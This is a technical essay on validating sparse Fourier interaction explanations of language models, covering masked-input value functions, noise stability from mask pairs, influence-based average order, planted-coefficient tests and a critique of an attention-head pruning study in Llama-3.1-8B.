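Lightly masked inputs have a weakness of their own, so they can't replace the uniform test. Take a pure parity of two features again, which single-feature effects don't explain at all over uniform masks, and keep each feature with probability 0.9:

| State | Share of masks | Parity | Best single-feature fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 81% | +1 | 0.96 |
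| One removed | 18% | −1 | −0.64 |
| Both removed | 1% | +1 | −2.24 |

The fit fails badly only in the last row, which covers 1% of the masks. Across all the masks in the table, its R² is 0.78, even though the function has no single-feature Fourier terms and the surrogate has no interaction terms. On uniform masks, the same surrogate has an R² of −1.69.

A linear formula can therefore easily score high on lightly masked inputs. The split of 1 − R² into missing energy and coefficient error also fails on these inputs, because different parities are correlated when features are kept more than half the time. An analyst should report the two kinds of test separately and, for the light masks, also report the score of a linear surrogate fitted to the same kind of mask. Comparisons of R² across papers that sample masks differently need the same caution.

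### Masked inputs the model was never trained on

Every test so far takes the value function as given and checks whether the surrogate reproduces it. A text with half its words replaced by a placeholder is unlike the text most models were trained on, so the model's output may reflect how it handles broken text. A surrogate could predict those outputs perfectly and still reveal little about how the model processes an ordinary prompt.

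Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement from validity in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An explanation has agreement if its scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and validity if training prepared the model for those interventions. Held-out R² measures only agreement, so testing on more masks cannot establish validity.

To solve this, they trained their language model, Steerling-8B, from the start to reconstruct passages with anywhere from none to all of the words replaced by a mask token. Removing words with that token therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on. They report benchmark results within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computation. This approach doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. Fine-tuning that model on masked text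 would make the inputs more familiar, but the explanation would then apply to the fine-tuned version.

An analyst can at least measure how much the replacement matters. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. For each input, they kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They then measured how often the explanation's words preserved the prediction better than random words did. For explanations based on attention weights, switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of the 28 model-task pairs across their threshold for positive evidence. For one Llama model on a logical entailment task, the explanation's words beat random words 86% of the time with deletion but 43% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figure was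 77% with both methods.

They worked with scores for single words, so these figures don't transfer directly to Fourier coefficients, but the same test can be used. The analyst queries the model on 1,000 test masks with a second kind of replacement and correlates the two sets of outputs. If the squared correlation is 0.6, then even a perfect surrogate for the first value function can explain at most 60% of the variance of the second, and the interactions on the list depend heavily on the replacement. Kang and colleagues used a single kind of replacement for each task, an "unknown word" token for text and blurring for images, so their R² values don't show how much the choice affected the results.

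## Measuring how spectral energy is spread across orders

Held-out R² measures how much of the variance a surrogate misses, but not whether the missing part consists of many small pairwise interactions or a few of order eight. Other measurements can narrow this down, and most need only the model's outputs under well-chosen masks, so errors in the recovery don't affect them.

### Comparing recovered energy with the variance

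The squared coefficients of f, excluding the constant, sum to its variance, so an analyst can compare the energy of a recovered list with that total. Suppose the variance is 1, the squared recovered coefficients sum to 0.62 and the held-out R² is 0.55. The list seems to hold 62% of the energy but explains only 55% of the variance, so some of the 0.62 must be error.

Write each recovered coefficient as the true one plus an error, F̂(k) = F(k) + δ(k). Let T be the true energy of the sets on the list and D the sum of the squared errors. With a variance of 1,

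recovered energy = T + D + 2 × (sum of F(k)δ(k))

R² = T − D

If the errors are uncorrelated with the coefficients, the last term of the first line is about zero. Then T + D = 0.62 and T − D = 0.55, so T = 0.585 and D = 0.035. The unlisted sets hold the remaining 0.415. Better estimates of the listed coefficients could raise R² to 0.585 at most, and any further gain would require adding new sets.

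The split is wrong when a method makes its coefficients systematically too small or too large:

| Errors in the listed coefficients | True T | Recovered energy | R² | Estimated T | Estimated D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated with the coefficients | 0.585 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.035 |
| All 20% too small | 0.70 | 0.448 | 0.672 | 0.56 | −0.112 |
| All 10% too large | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.495 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

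LASSO shrinks its coefficients by design, and boosted trees usually shrink theirs because they add many small corrections and stop early. Shrinkage is easy to notice, since a sum of squares can't be negative, but inflation has no such sign. Inflation arises when the same queries are used to select the sets and to estimate their coefficients, for the same reason that coefficients just above a detection threshold tend to look too large. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, has an optional last step that refits the largest coefficients on the original masks, which can remove the shrinkage and introduce some inflation.

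Whatever the errors are, the average of recovered energy and R², here 0.585, equals the sum of F(k)F̂(k) over the list. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T is therefore at least the square of that average divided by the recovered energy, or 0.585²/0.62 = 0.552. In the second and third rows of the table, this bound equals the true values of T, 0.70 and 0.50.

An analyst with 10,000 new masks can also estimate T directly by estimating each listed coefficient separately from each half of the masks, multiplying the two estimates, and summing the products over the coefficients. This estimate of T is unbiased, with an error of about 0.02. When the outputs are noisy, all of these comparisons need the variance of f alone, which is the variance of the outputs minus the noise variance s².

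### Energy by order from pairs of masks

A second measurement, noise stability, gives the distribution of energy over orders. O'Donnell's (2021) textbook on Boolean functions introduces it with an election in which some votes are misrecorded. The more often the outcome stays the same despite these errors, the more noise stable the voting rule is.

For a model, the analyst draws a random mask m and makes a second mask m′ from it. Each entry of m stays as it is with probability r, and otherwise a fresh coin flip replaces it. The model answers both masks, and the analyst multiplies the two outputs. Averaged over many pairs, the product is

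mean of f(m)f(m′) = Σₖ r^|k| F(k)²

where |k| is the order of the set k. To see why, take the parity of a single set. With probability r^|k|, none of its members is redrawn, and the parity is the same under both masks. If even one member is redrawn, the second parity is equally likely to match the first or to be its opposite, so the product averages zero. Products of two different parities also average zero.

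Higher-order terms therefore lose more of their energy. At r = 0.9, an order-1 term keeps 90% of its energy, an order-3 term 73%, an order-8 term 43% and an order-20 term 12%. The constant term loses none, so the analyst should subtract the mean output first.

Independent query noise makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. The errors in the two outputs are unrelated to each other and to f, so the products that involve them average to zero.

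The average product at a single value of r is enough to bound the high-order energy. Suppose the variance is 1 and the average product at r = 0.9 is 0.80, so the total loss is 0.20. Energy of order 6 or more loses at least 47% at this r, so at most 0.20/0.47 = 43% of the energy can be there. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) uses a bound of this kind, but its lemma, as printed, has the wrong base for the logarithm and gives a negative threshold for the order. Counting the 10% that even order-1 terms must lose lowers the 43% bound to 27%.

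Several values of r give a coarse profile, but different spectra can produce nearly the same average products. For example, one spectrum might have 12.5% of its energy at order 1, 75% at order 3 and 12.5% at order 5, while another has half at order 2 and half at order 4. Their average products differ by 0.010 or less for every r between 0 and 1. The sampling error with 10,000 pairs is also about 0.010, so that many pairs would not separate the two spectra at any positive r.

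Negative values of r solve this particular problem. O'Donnell defines noise stability down to r = −1, where m′ is the complement of m and keeps only what m removes. Odd-order terms change sign between the two masks and even-order terms don't, so the average product is the even-order energy minus the odd-order energy. It is −1 for the first spectrum and +1 for the second.

High orders remain hard to tell apart. A spectrum entirely at order 8 gives values within 0.017 of those from an equal mix of orders 6 and 10 at every r. A realistic aim is to estimate the energy in four groups: order 1, order 2, orders 3 to 5, and orders above 5.

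Each query can also be used for more than one value of r. An exercise in the same textbook shows that redrawing a mask twice in succession with r = 0.8 is equivalent to redrawing it once with r = 0.64. A chain of five masks, each redrawn from the one before with r = 0.8, therefore contains four pairs at 0.8, three at 0.64, two at 0.51 and one at 0.41. The ten pairs share masks, so they carry less information than ten independent pairs.

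### Applying the pairs to what the surrogate missed

The most useful function to put through this procedure is the residual, the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's prediction. Its coefficients are the missing ones plus the errors in the listed ones, and the energy formula applies to them without change. In the example, the residual has a variance of 0.45. Here is what the average product would be for five explanations of it, with 100 features:

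| Source of the unexplained variance | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Order 3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.06 | −0.45 |
| Order 6 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Spread evenly over all 2^100 coefficients | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 5,000 pairs per column, each entry has a sampling error of about 0.01 or less, so these cases are easy to tell apart, though real residuals will be mixtures of them. The surrogate must not have been fitted on any of the masks, and the held-out R² masks can serve as the first member of each pair. Each column then requires 5,000 more queries.

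Only the r = 1 column, which is the repeated query from the section on noise, distinguishes a dense but deterministic spectrum from a noisy model.

Mask pairs don't show how many coefficients share the energy. A residual gives the same rows whether an energy of 0.45 is in one pair of words or spread over all 4,950 pairs.

### Average order from single flips

A cheaper summary of the spectrum is its average order, weighted by energy. The analyst draws a random mask, flips one randomly chosen feature, and squares the change in the output. Then

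average order = (n/4) × (mean squared change) / (variance of f)

Flipping feature i reverses the sign of every term whose set contains i, so the output changes by twice the sum of those terms. The mean squared change is four times the energy of the sets that contain i, and O'Donnell calls a quarter of it the influence of the feature. Adding up the influences of all features gives the total influence, Σₖ |k| F(k)², because each set's energy is counted once per member. When the outputs are ±1, the total influence equals average sensitivity. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012), a set of lecture notes, also describes it as a measure of a function's "average degree".

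In the invented review, flipping "impress" changes the score by 2 in every context, a squared change of 4. For "never" and for "fails", the squared changes are 4, 36, 16 and 64, which average 30. The mean over the three words is 64/3, and multiplying by 3/4 gives 16. The average order is this divided by the variance of 7.75, or 2.06. Calculating it from the coefficients gives the same result, (0.5 × 1 + 6.25 × 2 + 1 × 3)/7.75.

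The lowest possible average order is 1, for a function with only order-1 terms. If the average is 1.8, at most 0.8/5 = 16% of the energy can be at order 6 or above, since every other term has at least order 1. Tsui and Aghazadeh computed this average for ESM2 from complete transforms, but left out the orders above 5. Computing it from single flips doesn't require leaving out any orders.

Query noise inflates the estimated average order. The two outputs in a pair have independent errors, each with variance s², so their difference has an extra variance of 2s², and multiplying by n/4 adds ns²/2 to the estimate. For a function with 100 features, a variance of 1 and a true average order of 1.5, a noise variance of 0.05 adds 2.5 and raises the estimate to 4.0. With 1,000 features, it would add 25. Noise looks like high-order structure because a function that changes at random with every mask has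 most of its energy near order n/2.

The analyst can estimate s² from repeated queries and subtract 2s² from the mean squared change. A 10% error in that estimate still leaves an error in the average order of 0.25 with 100 features and 2.5 with 1,000. Mask pairs at r = 0.5 or 0.8 are safer for sampled outputs.

Irregularity in a deterministic output also raises the average order, and no correction removes it because it is part of f. In the attention-head example, close-call questions put about 8% of the variance in accuracy into a dense remainder over 96 heads, with an average order of about 48. This remainder adds 0.08 × 48 = 3.8 to the overall average order, even if every regular effect involves only one or two heads. A profile from mask pairs is therefore needed before concluding from a high average order that the model combines many features at once.

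The influences of individual features are often more informative than their sum, because the analyst can compare each feature's measured influence with the energy of the listed sets that contain it. If a recovery of the review missed the order-3 term, the listed sets containing "impress" would have no energy, while its measured influence is 1. The analyst could then tell that interactions involving "impress" are missing, but not which other words they involve. Flipping each of 100 features in 50 random masks takes 5,050 queries and estimates each influence to within about 20%. Butler and colleagues include influence among the scores they can compute from a recovered list, but a score computed that way leaves out any interactions missing from the list.

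### Counting large coefficients without identifying them

Sparsity is a separate property from order, and theorists have studied how to test for it directly. The simplest case is testing for a single coefficient, as in the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, which O'Donnell's lecture notes present for functions with outputs of ±1. The test queries two random masks and their XOR, and passes if the third output is the product of the first two. The probability of passing is one half plus half the sum of the cubes of the Fourier coefficients. A function that nearly always passes must therefore be close to a single parity, which can be of any order.

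For larger numbers of coefficients, *Structure of sparse Boolean functions over Abelian groups* (2024) credits Gopalan and colleagues (2011) with the first study of the problem. Their test also assumes outputs of ±1. Yaroslavtsev and Zhou (2019), in *Fast Fourier Sparsity Testing*, treat real-valued functions, such as logits. They point out that a yes-or-no test for exact sparsity is pointless on a noisy spectrum, because nearly every coefficient is non-zero and the answer is always "not sparse". They instead estimate how much of the energy is in the s largest coefficients.

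Their method sorts the coefficients into bins with a random matrix M, as SPEX does, but measures only each bin's energy. For bin j, that is the average of

(−1)^(ℓ·j) f(m) f(m ⊕ Mᵀℓ)

over random masks m and random vectors ℓ, where ⊕ is the entry-by-entry XOR. The same pairs serve all the bins. If there are enough bins, the s largest coefficients mostly land in different ones, and the s fullest bins hold about as much energy as those coefficients do.

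Yaroslavtsev and Zhou prove that a number of queries proportional to s is enough for a fixed accuracy, and that any method that fixes its queries in advance needs at least on the order of √s queries. Neither bound depends on the number of features, but the constants are large. For s = 100 and an error of 0.1, their formula requires two million bins and about a million pairs.

A SPEX run already contains the data for a rough version of this measurement. It has one value per shift for each bin, and the average of the squared values approximates the bin's energy if the shifts behave like random ones. With 256 bins and 41 values each, a bin of purely diffuse energy holds about 0.39% of the variance, give or take 0.09%. A coefficient with 1% of the variance raises its bin to about 1.4%, which is easy to see, but the decoder usually rejects it because passing the cosine test takes about 1.6%. A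 bin's energy doesn't depend on the order of its coefficients, so a large order-8 interaction shows up as one high-energy bin in each group of masks, although the decoder can never identify it.

After a run, the analyst should look at the bins that remain well above the diffuse level once SPEX has subtracted every coefficient on its list. If there are many, SPEX missed some sizeable coefficients because they were slightly too small, were of too high an order, or collided with each other. If there are none and the unexplained variance is still large, the energy is diffuse.

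### Repeating the recovery

Another check is to rerun the recovery with new random matrices and compare the lists of recovered sets. New matrices put the coefficients into new bins, so a set that made the first list because of a collision should almost never reappear. Sets with large enough true coefficients reappear nearly every time.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many sets both runs missed, by the method that ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping. Suppose that the first run returns 80 sets, the second returns 84, and 60 are on both lists. The second run found 60 of the first run's 80 sets, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the sets that SPEX could have found, there are 84 / 0.75 = 112 such sets. The two lists together contain 104, so about eight are on neither.

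This is a lower estimate because large coefficients appear on both lists and small ones on neither, which makes the success rate look higher than it is for the small ones. The calculation also treats every listed set as real. Neither run can detect sets of six or more features, or isolated interactions that boosted trees can't find. Two runs can therefore agree perfectly while missing the same interactions, so agreement shows that a list is reproducible but is weak evidence that it is complete.

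For 100 features, each repetition with SPEX takes another 31,488 queries. With ProxySPEX, the second run needs new masks as well as a new random seed for the trees, because refitting on the old masks tests only the randomness of the fitting.

### Planting a known coefficient

An analyst can measure a method's chance of missing an interaction by adding a known one to the recorded outputs. For a chosen set k and size a, the analyst adds a × (−1)^(m·k) to the output for every mask m and runs the recovery on the result. The altered outputs are exactly those of a model with one more interaction and otherwise the same spectrum and noise, so the test needs no new queries.

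Repeating this with 100 random sets for each order and size gives a detection rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. For SPEX with its usual settings, the decoder's arithmetic implies a rate of zero at order 6 and a rate that rises steeply with size at lower orders. The steepness depends on the diffuse energy in the prompt, so it is better to measure the rate than to rely on the calculation.

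The rates can also correct a count for missed pairs. If a list has 12 pairs of a certain size and the recovery found 60% of planted pairs of that size, the model probably has about 20 such pairs.

The planted structure has to resemble the kind the analyst is worried about, since a lone parity of five features favours SPEX and a complete hierarchy favours ProxySPEX. The analyst should plant an AND of eight features to test whether a recovery would detect a fact that takes eight sentences to establish. For order-1 terms, the planted coefficient adds to any existing one, so the test should look for a change in the estimate.

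Planting interactions measures how well a method would find them, but can't show that the model has any. A detection rate of zero at order 6 matters if the share of energy estimated from mask pairs at that order is 20%, but hardly matters if it is 1%.

### Complete transforms of ten features

The last check uses no sampling. The analyst picks ten features, fixes the others, and queries all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. The Fourier transform then gives every coefficient of this smaller function exactly, including the one of order 10. This takes 3% as many queries as a SPEX run on 100 features. If the outputs are noisy, each coefficient has an error of s/32.

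Fixing the other features in the same way in the surrogate gives its prediction for the smaller function. Comparing the two sets of 1,024 coefficients one by one shows which interactions are false, missing or the wrong size. Neither R² nor the mask pairs can show this.

Each coefficient of the smaller function, however, is a sum of original coefficients, because an interaction that includes features outside the ten still acts through its members among the ten. In the review, the coefficient of the pair "never, fails" is 2.5. It becomes 3.5 with "impress" fixed as kept and 1.5 with "impress" fixed as removed, because the order-3 term adds to it or subtracts from it. A complete transform of a few features therefore makes interactions look lower in order than they are. Repeating the transform with several random settings of the other features shows which coefficients involve outside features,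 because those coefficients change.

The choice of features also matters. Ten words chosen at random from 100 include both members of a given pair less than 1% of the time, so most transforms of random subsets would show little beyond single-word effects. Measured influences are a good way to choose the ten. Alternatively, the analyst can divide the prompt into ten blocks, such as paragraphs, and mask whole blocks. This covers the entire input, but the parity of two words in the same block becomes constant, so its coefficient can't be measured.

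### What researchers have measured on language models

Complete transforms have the best record of these checks, since they showed the higher-order energy that Tsui and Aghazadeh couldn't recover from ESM2 with q-SFT. But the features there were choices between two amino acids, so the result doesn't carry over directly to masked prompts.

Haris and colleagues come closest to applying mask pairs to text models. For sequences of 256 tokens, they calculated upper bounds on the share of energy at degree 15 and above:

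| Model | Bound from average sensitivity | Bound from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| BERT | 4% | 2% |
| RoBERTa | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma | 4.3% | 1.6% |

These numbers are low, but they don't show that masked prompts have low-order spectra. Haris and colleagues perturb real-valued inputs with Gaussian noise instead of removing words, and their degree counts powers of those inputs, so a nonlinear response to one token already has a degree above 1. A bound at degree 15 also allows any amount of energy at orders 6 to 14, which SPEX can't decode. They also report that all 256 tokens have some influence, but 5 to 10 have far more than the rest, and the first and last tokens consistently have the most. That is encouraging for sparse recovery, though it also comes from real-valued inputs rather than masked prompts.

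Most published breakdowns of energy by order, such as the one in *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models*, are computed from the recovered coefficients, so they can't independently check the recovery. Estimating the energy from pairs of masks would suit that paper's value function well, because the function averages the scores of randomly generated sequences and that randomness would cancel.

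Published work applying SPEX or ProxySPEX to language model outputs doesn't seem to have used energy balance, repeated runs or planted coefficients. The nearest equivalent is a pair of synthetic functions that Butler and colleagues built, but these didn't involve a language model, so they lacked the diffuse energy that makes real recoveries difficult. The omission is hard to justify by the number of queries needed, because planting needs none and energy balance needs only the test masks that these papers already use.

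## What to do when the checks fail

The checks narrow down why a recovery failed, and the remedy depends on the cause. The figures in this table are for 100 features, starting from a SPEX run with b = 8 and t = 5.

| What the checks show | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Some bins still stand out, and the missing energy is of low order | Raise b by one | 31,488 more queries |
| Many small terms at orders 1 and 2 | Regress on all single features and pairs | Computing time only |
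| Some bins still stand out, and the missing energy is above order 5 | Raise t to 10 | 59,136 queries |
| A few features have most of the influence | Run a complete transform of ten features | 1,024 queries per setting of the rest |
| The energy is spread thinly over many features | Group the features | Interactions inside a group disappear |
| A probability or accuracy is near its limits | Use a logit | None, if the analyst saved it |
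| The output stays at its minimum on nearly every mask | Keep more features per mask, or fit AND terms | New masks |
| None of these helps | Report a low-order approximation, or no list | None |

### Adding bins

Each step in b doubles the number of queries and halves the expected interference in a bin. Kang and colleagues give these totals for SPEX:

| Features | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
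| 8–11 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 37–92 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

The running time depends much less on the number of features than on b. At 1.7 seconds per mask, the speed of the attention-head experiment, a run on 96 heads would take 15 hours with b = 8 and 60 hours with b = 10.

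An analyst who raises b can reuse the old queries, because adding a row to each matrix M keeps all the existing masks as half of the new design. Only the other half needs new queries. This nesting also lets the analyst predict, without new queries, whether raising b further will help. A quarter of the queries in a b = 8 run form a complete b = 6 run, and half of them form a b = 7 run. The analyst can run the recovery on each subset and on the full set, then score all three surrogates on the same test masks. If R² hardly rises from b = 6 to b = 8, going to b = 9 will probably add little.

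Extra bins help when a moderate number of coefficients fall just below the detection limit, but a flat spectrum needs too many of them. Peeling can handle about 2.46 large coefficients per bin in each of the three groups of masks, and with 100 features each bin takes 41 queries. Even in ideal conditions, SPEX therefore needs about 50 queries per coefficient when the coefficients are equal, or half a million queries for 10,000 of them. If the analyst stopped at b = 10, after 125,952 queries, each bin would hold about ten of the 10,000 coefficients, and SPEX would find one or two in total. A spectrum that is flat over all 2^100 coefficients would require more masks than exist.

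### Small effects and high orders

When the unexplained variance comes from many small pairwise terms, changing the method helps more than adding queries. Suppose a SPEX surrogate leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and tests on mask pairs show that most of it is at order 2. A coefficient must then account for about 0.75% of the variance to pass SPEX's cosine test. A regression on all 5,050 single features and pairs, fitted to the same 31,488 queries, can detect coefficients that account for about 0.03%.

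Kang and colleagues recommend something similar for small problems. They say that LASSO on all low-order parities usually predicts better than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, which use AND terms. They also say that a refined SPEX would choose between this regression and the decoder based on the number of features and the expected interaction order. Computation limits this regression on larger problems. With 1,000 features and 43,008 masks, the data table for pairs has about 21 billion entries.

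Raising t to 10 to capture interactions above order 5 requires 76 shifts for 100 features. The check bits of the longer code differ from the old ones, so nearly all of the 59,136 queries are new. The change helps only if the high-order energy is concentrated in a few large coefficients. If it is spread over thousands of sets, none of them will pass the cosine test at any t.

A complete transform of the ten most influential features takes fewer queries and covers interactions of every order among them. With all the other features kept in place, it measures how the ten interact in nearly the full prompt, which is often what the analyst wants to know. Checking for interactions with the other features takes another 1,024 queries for each random setting of those features.

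### Grouping features

Masking whole sentences instead of words reduces n, the number of inputs to mask. This only modestly reduces the number of SPEX queries, from 43,008 for 1,000 words to 27,648 for 50 sentences. Grouping helps more when there are about 16 groups or fewer, because a complete transform is then feasible and the spectrum doesn't need to be sparse.

Grouping features is a form of aliasing. Each coefficient of the grouped function is the sum of all the original coefficients whose sets contain an odd number of features from each group in that coefficient's set and an even number from every other group. In the invented review, treating "never fails" as one feature leaves four masks, with scores of 0, 2, 2 and 4. The phrase and "impress" each add 2, with no interaction between them. A formula with only single-feature terms therefore has an R² of 1.00, and the double negative no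 longer appears in the spectrum.

Grouping words into passages is acceptable for finding which passages matter, but not for finding how the words inside a passage combine. To study that, the analyst can split the influential groups and run a second transform on their parts. Grouping also doesn't guarantee a spectrum that is easy to recover, since SPEX explained only 57% to 87% of the variance on HotpotQA, where the features were already sentences.

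Attention heads also have natural groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, four neighbouring heads share the same key and value computations, so 96 heads form 24 groups. Masking whole layers would need a different ablation from the one in the ProxySPEX study, because the study's code multiplies each layer's output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept, which is undefined when no heads are kept.

### Changing the output or the basis

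An analyst who saved the model's scores can switch from a probability to a logit, or from accuracy to the average log-odds of the right answer, without new queries. The interactions then describe the new output, so a user who cares about pass or fail may still need the original output, even if it is harder to work with. An analyst who tries several scales should report all of them, because the one with the highest R² doesn't always answer the user's question.

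Using an average instead of an extreme can also help. When *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* repeated its comparison with a second scoring function, the log-likelihood under the protein language model ProtGPT2, the average over generated sequences again tended to give a higher R² than the maximum.

Detecting a large AND requires masks that keep more features. If each feature is kept with probability 0.9, an AND of eight features is active on 43% of masks, compared with 0.4% under uniform masks. SPEX can't use such masks because its bins depend on the XOR structure, but a tree ensemble or a regression can. A function fitted to these masks may be inaccurate on heavily masked inputs.

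The analyst can also change the basis. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference (2026)* writes a language model's output as a sum of AND terms and OR terms, where an OR term covers words that can replace one another. An input usually yields 50 to 150 interactions with a sizeable effect. This count depends partly on how the method splits the output between the two kinds of term, because AND terms alone can represent any function. AND terms also amplify noise. A complete transform of ten features uses 1,024 outputs, and the analyst can compute both the AND and the Fourier coefficients from them to see which basis needs fewer terms.

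### Adaptive masks and model internals

SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the queries can run in parallel. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both suggest choosing later masks based on earlier results, or using information from inside the model. Work from 2026 covers parts of this, but nobody seems to have published a version of SPEX or ProxySPEX that does either.

The closest adaptive method chooses features for a predictive model, which is a different problem. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling (2026)* trains models on small subsets of the features and draws the useful features more often in later rounds. It proves that the procedure can recover two features that matter only as a pair, which greedy trees fail to do. The pair's effect must be stronger if the procedure draws either feature less often, so the pair becomes harder to find when one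 of its features is underestimated in an early round.

A model's internal information, such as its gradients and attention weights, can suggest which interactions to estimate. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers (2026)* scores features by gradients and attention weights, forms pairs from the high scorers, and estimates only those pairs with masked queries. It therefore never estimates a pair whose features both score low. *H-Sets (2026)* starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which can detect a pair in an image classifier even if neither feature has a first-order effect. However, derivatives describe small changes to an input, so they may not reflect the effects of masking, which makes large changes.

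Regression works well with a list of candidate sets. Five hundred candidates of any order add only 500 columns to the fit. A threshold of 3.9 standard errors is enough to control false findings, compared with 6.2 when testing all sets of up to five among 100 features. If the candidates are wrong, their coefficients will be small and the held-out R² will stay low, so the failure can be detected.

*Mechanistic Tomography (2026)* applies a similar approach to transformer components, adding products of pairs of components to a first-order regression. It recommends testing the result on masks not used in the fit and on a second mask design that separates terms the first could not distinguish. Its error bound holds only if the fitted terms are distinguishable under the chosen masks, which the analyst has to check.

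Theory may also give better guarantees for fixed masks. *A Nonadaptive Sparse Fourier Transform in Every Dimension (2026)* gives a near-optimal bound on the number of samples, in a setting that includes functions of zero-one masks. The work began as an attempt to get stronger guarantees on the recovery error, which SPEX lacks. Such guarantees still depend on how much energy lies outside the largest coefficients, so they can't make a dense spectrum recoverable.

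### When to leave out the list

If the unexplained share stays large, the analyst can still report a low-order approximation. A finding such as "single words and pairs explain 62% of the variance over random masks, and most of the rest lies above order 2" is useful. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX barely outperformed a regression on single words, so for most purposes the regression is better to publish because it is easier to read.

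If new masks confirm the largest coefficients, the analyst can report them as a partial list even when R² is low, along with the share of variance they account for. If the estimates shrink towards zero on new masks, or a second run with new matrices returns different sets, the analyst should not publish a list.

### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

These questions apply to the ProxySPEX experiment on attention heads. Butler and colleagues studied three groups of 96 heads, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. Running the 5,000 queries for each group took about two and a half hours. The researchers used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and tested the pruned models on 111 history questions that the queries hadn't used.

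At the same pruning level, ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than LASSO or the best of 5,000 random masks. The surrogate's interaction energy also grew with depth, mainly between heads of the same layer. In their April 2026 article, Butler and colleagues state this as a fact about the model, writing that early heads contribute "largely independently" and that in later layers most of the contribution comes from interactions within a layer.

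The pruning result shows that the surrogate can pick good sets of heads, and it is some evidence that interactions matter, since the LASSO had only single-head terms. But it doesn't test the energy split, because applying an increasing function such as an exponential to the surrogate's predictions would change the energy at every order without changing which heads it picks. The test also uses only one mask per method in each of nine settings. With 111 questions and an accuracy near 70%, each score has a standard error of about four points, although comparing methods on the same questions reduces the error in the difference.

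A simpler method can find important heads equally well. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used a LASSO without interactions to find five heads whose removal most damages mathematical ability in the same model:

| Method | Masks | Heads searched | Change in GSM8K accuracy | Change in arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
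| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | −41.9 points | −61.2 points |
| LASSO | 300 | 1,024 | −41.1 points | −61.2 points |
| LASSO | 100 | 1,024 | −34.1 points | −46.1 points |

The comparison gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original number of masks, but it also restricted the search to layers 14–16, where the two most important heads lie. Those two alone account for a 35-point drop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Finding a few dominant heads is easier than choosing which heads to keep, so the result doesn't contradict the pruning experiment. But it shows that success at picking heads is weak evidence about interactions.

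The paper's text, including the appendix and figure caption, doesn't give a held-out R² for the attention-head surrogates, and neither does the April article. ProxySPEX chooses its tree settings by cross-validation, so it must have computed a related score on the 5,000 masks. Without an R², readers can't tell whether the energy split covers 90% of the variance or 20%.

Noise is one thing other than a real change in the network that could affect the split. Late layers may have little influence on accuracy, so irregular flips on close-call questions would make up more of the variance there, and the trees could fit some of those flips as interactions. Noise can't easily explain why the growth is mainly within layers, because two-thirds of all pairs among the 96 heads span two layers, and about the same share of chance interactions should too.

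The rescaling is a better candidate, since it makes each head's effect depend on how many others in its layer remain. But if the network otherwise responded linearly, the rescaling would put only about 3% of the variance into within-layer pairs. A nonlinear response could raise that share, and repeating the 5,000 queries without rescaling would show how much the rescaling contributes.

The early layers raise a separate problem. Bair and colleagues found two heads in the second layer that each lower mathematics scores by 81 points when removed alone. Removing one also lowers the average of four general benchmarks, including MMLU, by 38 points, and removing the other lowers it by 26. Uniform masks keep both heads only a quarter of the time, so if accuracy is close to guessing on the other masks, the experiment reveals little about the remaining heads. An AND of the two heads would also put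 a third of its variance in their pairwise interaction, which fits poorly with a mostly linear spectrum. The two studies used different questions and only one rescaled the surviving heads, so both findings may be correct. A complete transform of ten early heads, including these two, would take 29 minutes.

Mask pairs can measure the energy split without a surrogate. Each pair consists of a recorded mask and a copy that keeps its entries for one layer but redraws the 64 entries of the other two. The average product of the two accuracies, after subtracting the mean from each, equals the energy of all sets that lie wholly inside the layer, because the contribution of any other set averages to zero. Summing over the layers gives the combined single-head and within-layer energy. The rest of the variance, including nearly all of that from the irregular flips, comes from sets that span layers.

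The single-head part needs no new queries because it is the sum of the 96 squared order-1 estimates from the recorded outputs, minus the amount chance would add, about 2% of the variance. Measuring with 1,000 mask pairs per layer takes 85 minutes per group of layers and has an error of about 3% to 4% of the variance for each layer. Computing a held-out R² on 1,000 new masks takes another 28 minutes. The trees' split describes the model's accuracy under this ablation if it agrees with the mask pairs, and otherwise describes only the trees.

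### What to report

A reader needs the following items to judge a list of recovered interactions. The right-hand column shows which of them the attention-head study provides.

| Item | Attention-head study |
|---|---|
| The output, its scale and how masking removes a feature | Yes |
| The number of masks and how the analyst drew them | Yes |
| The highest order the search allows, and the number of coefficients kept | Only the tree depths tried |
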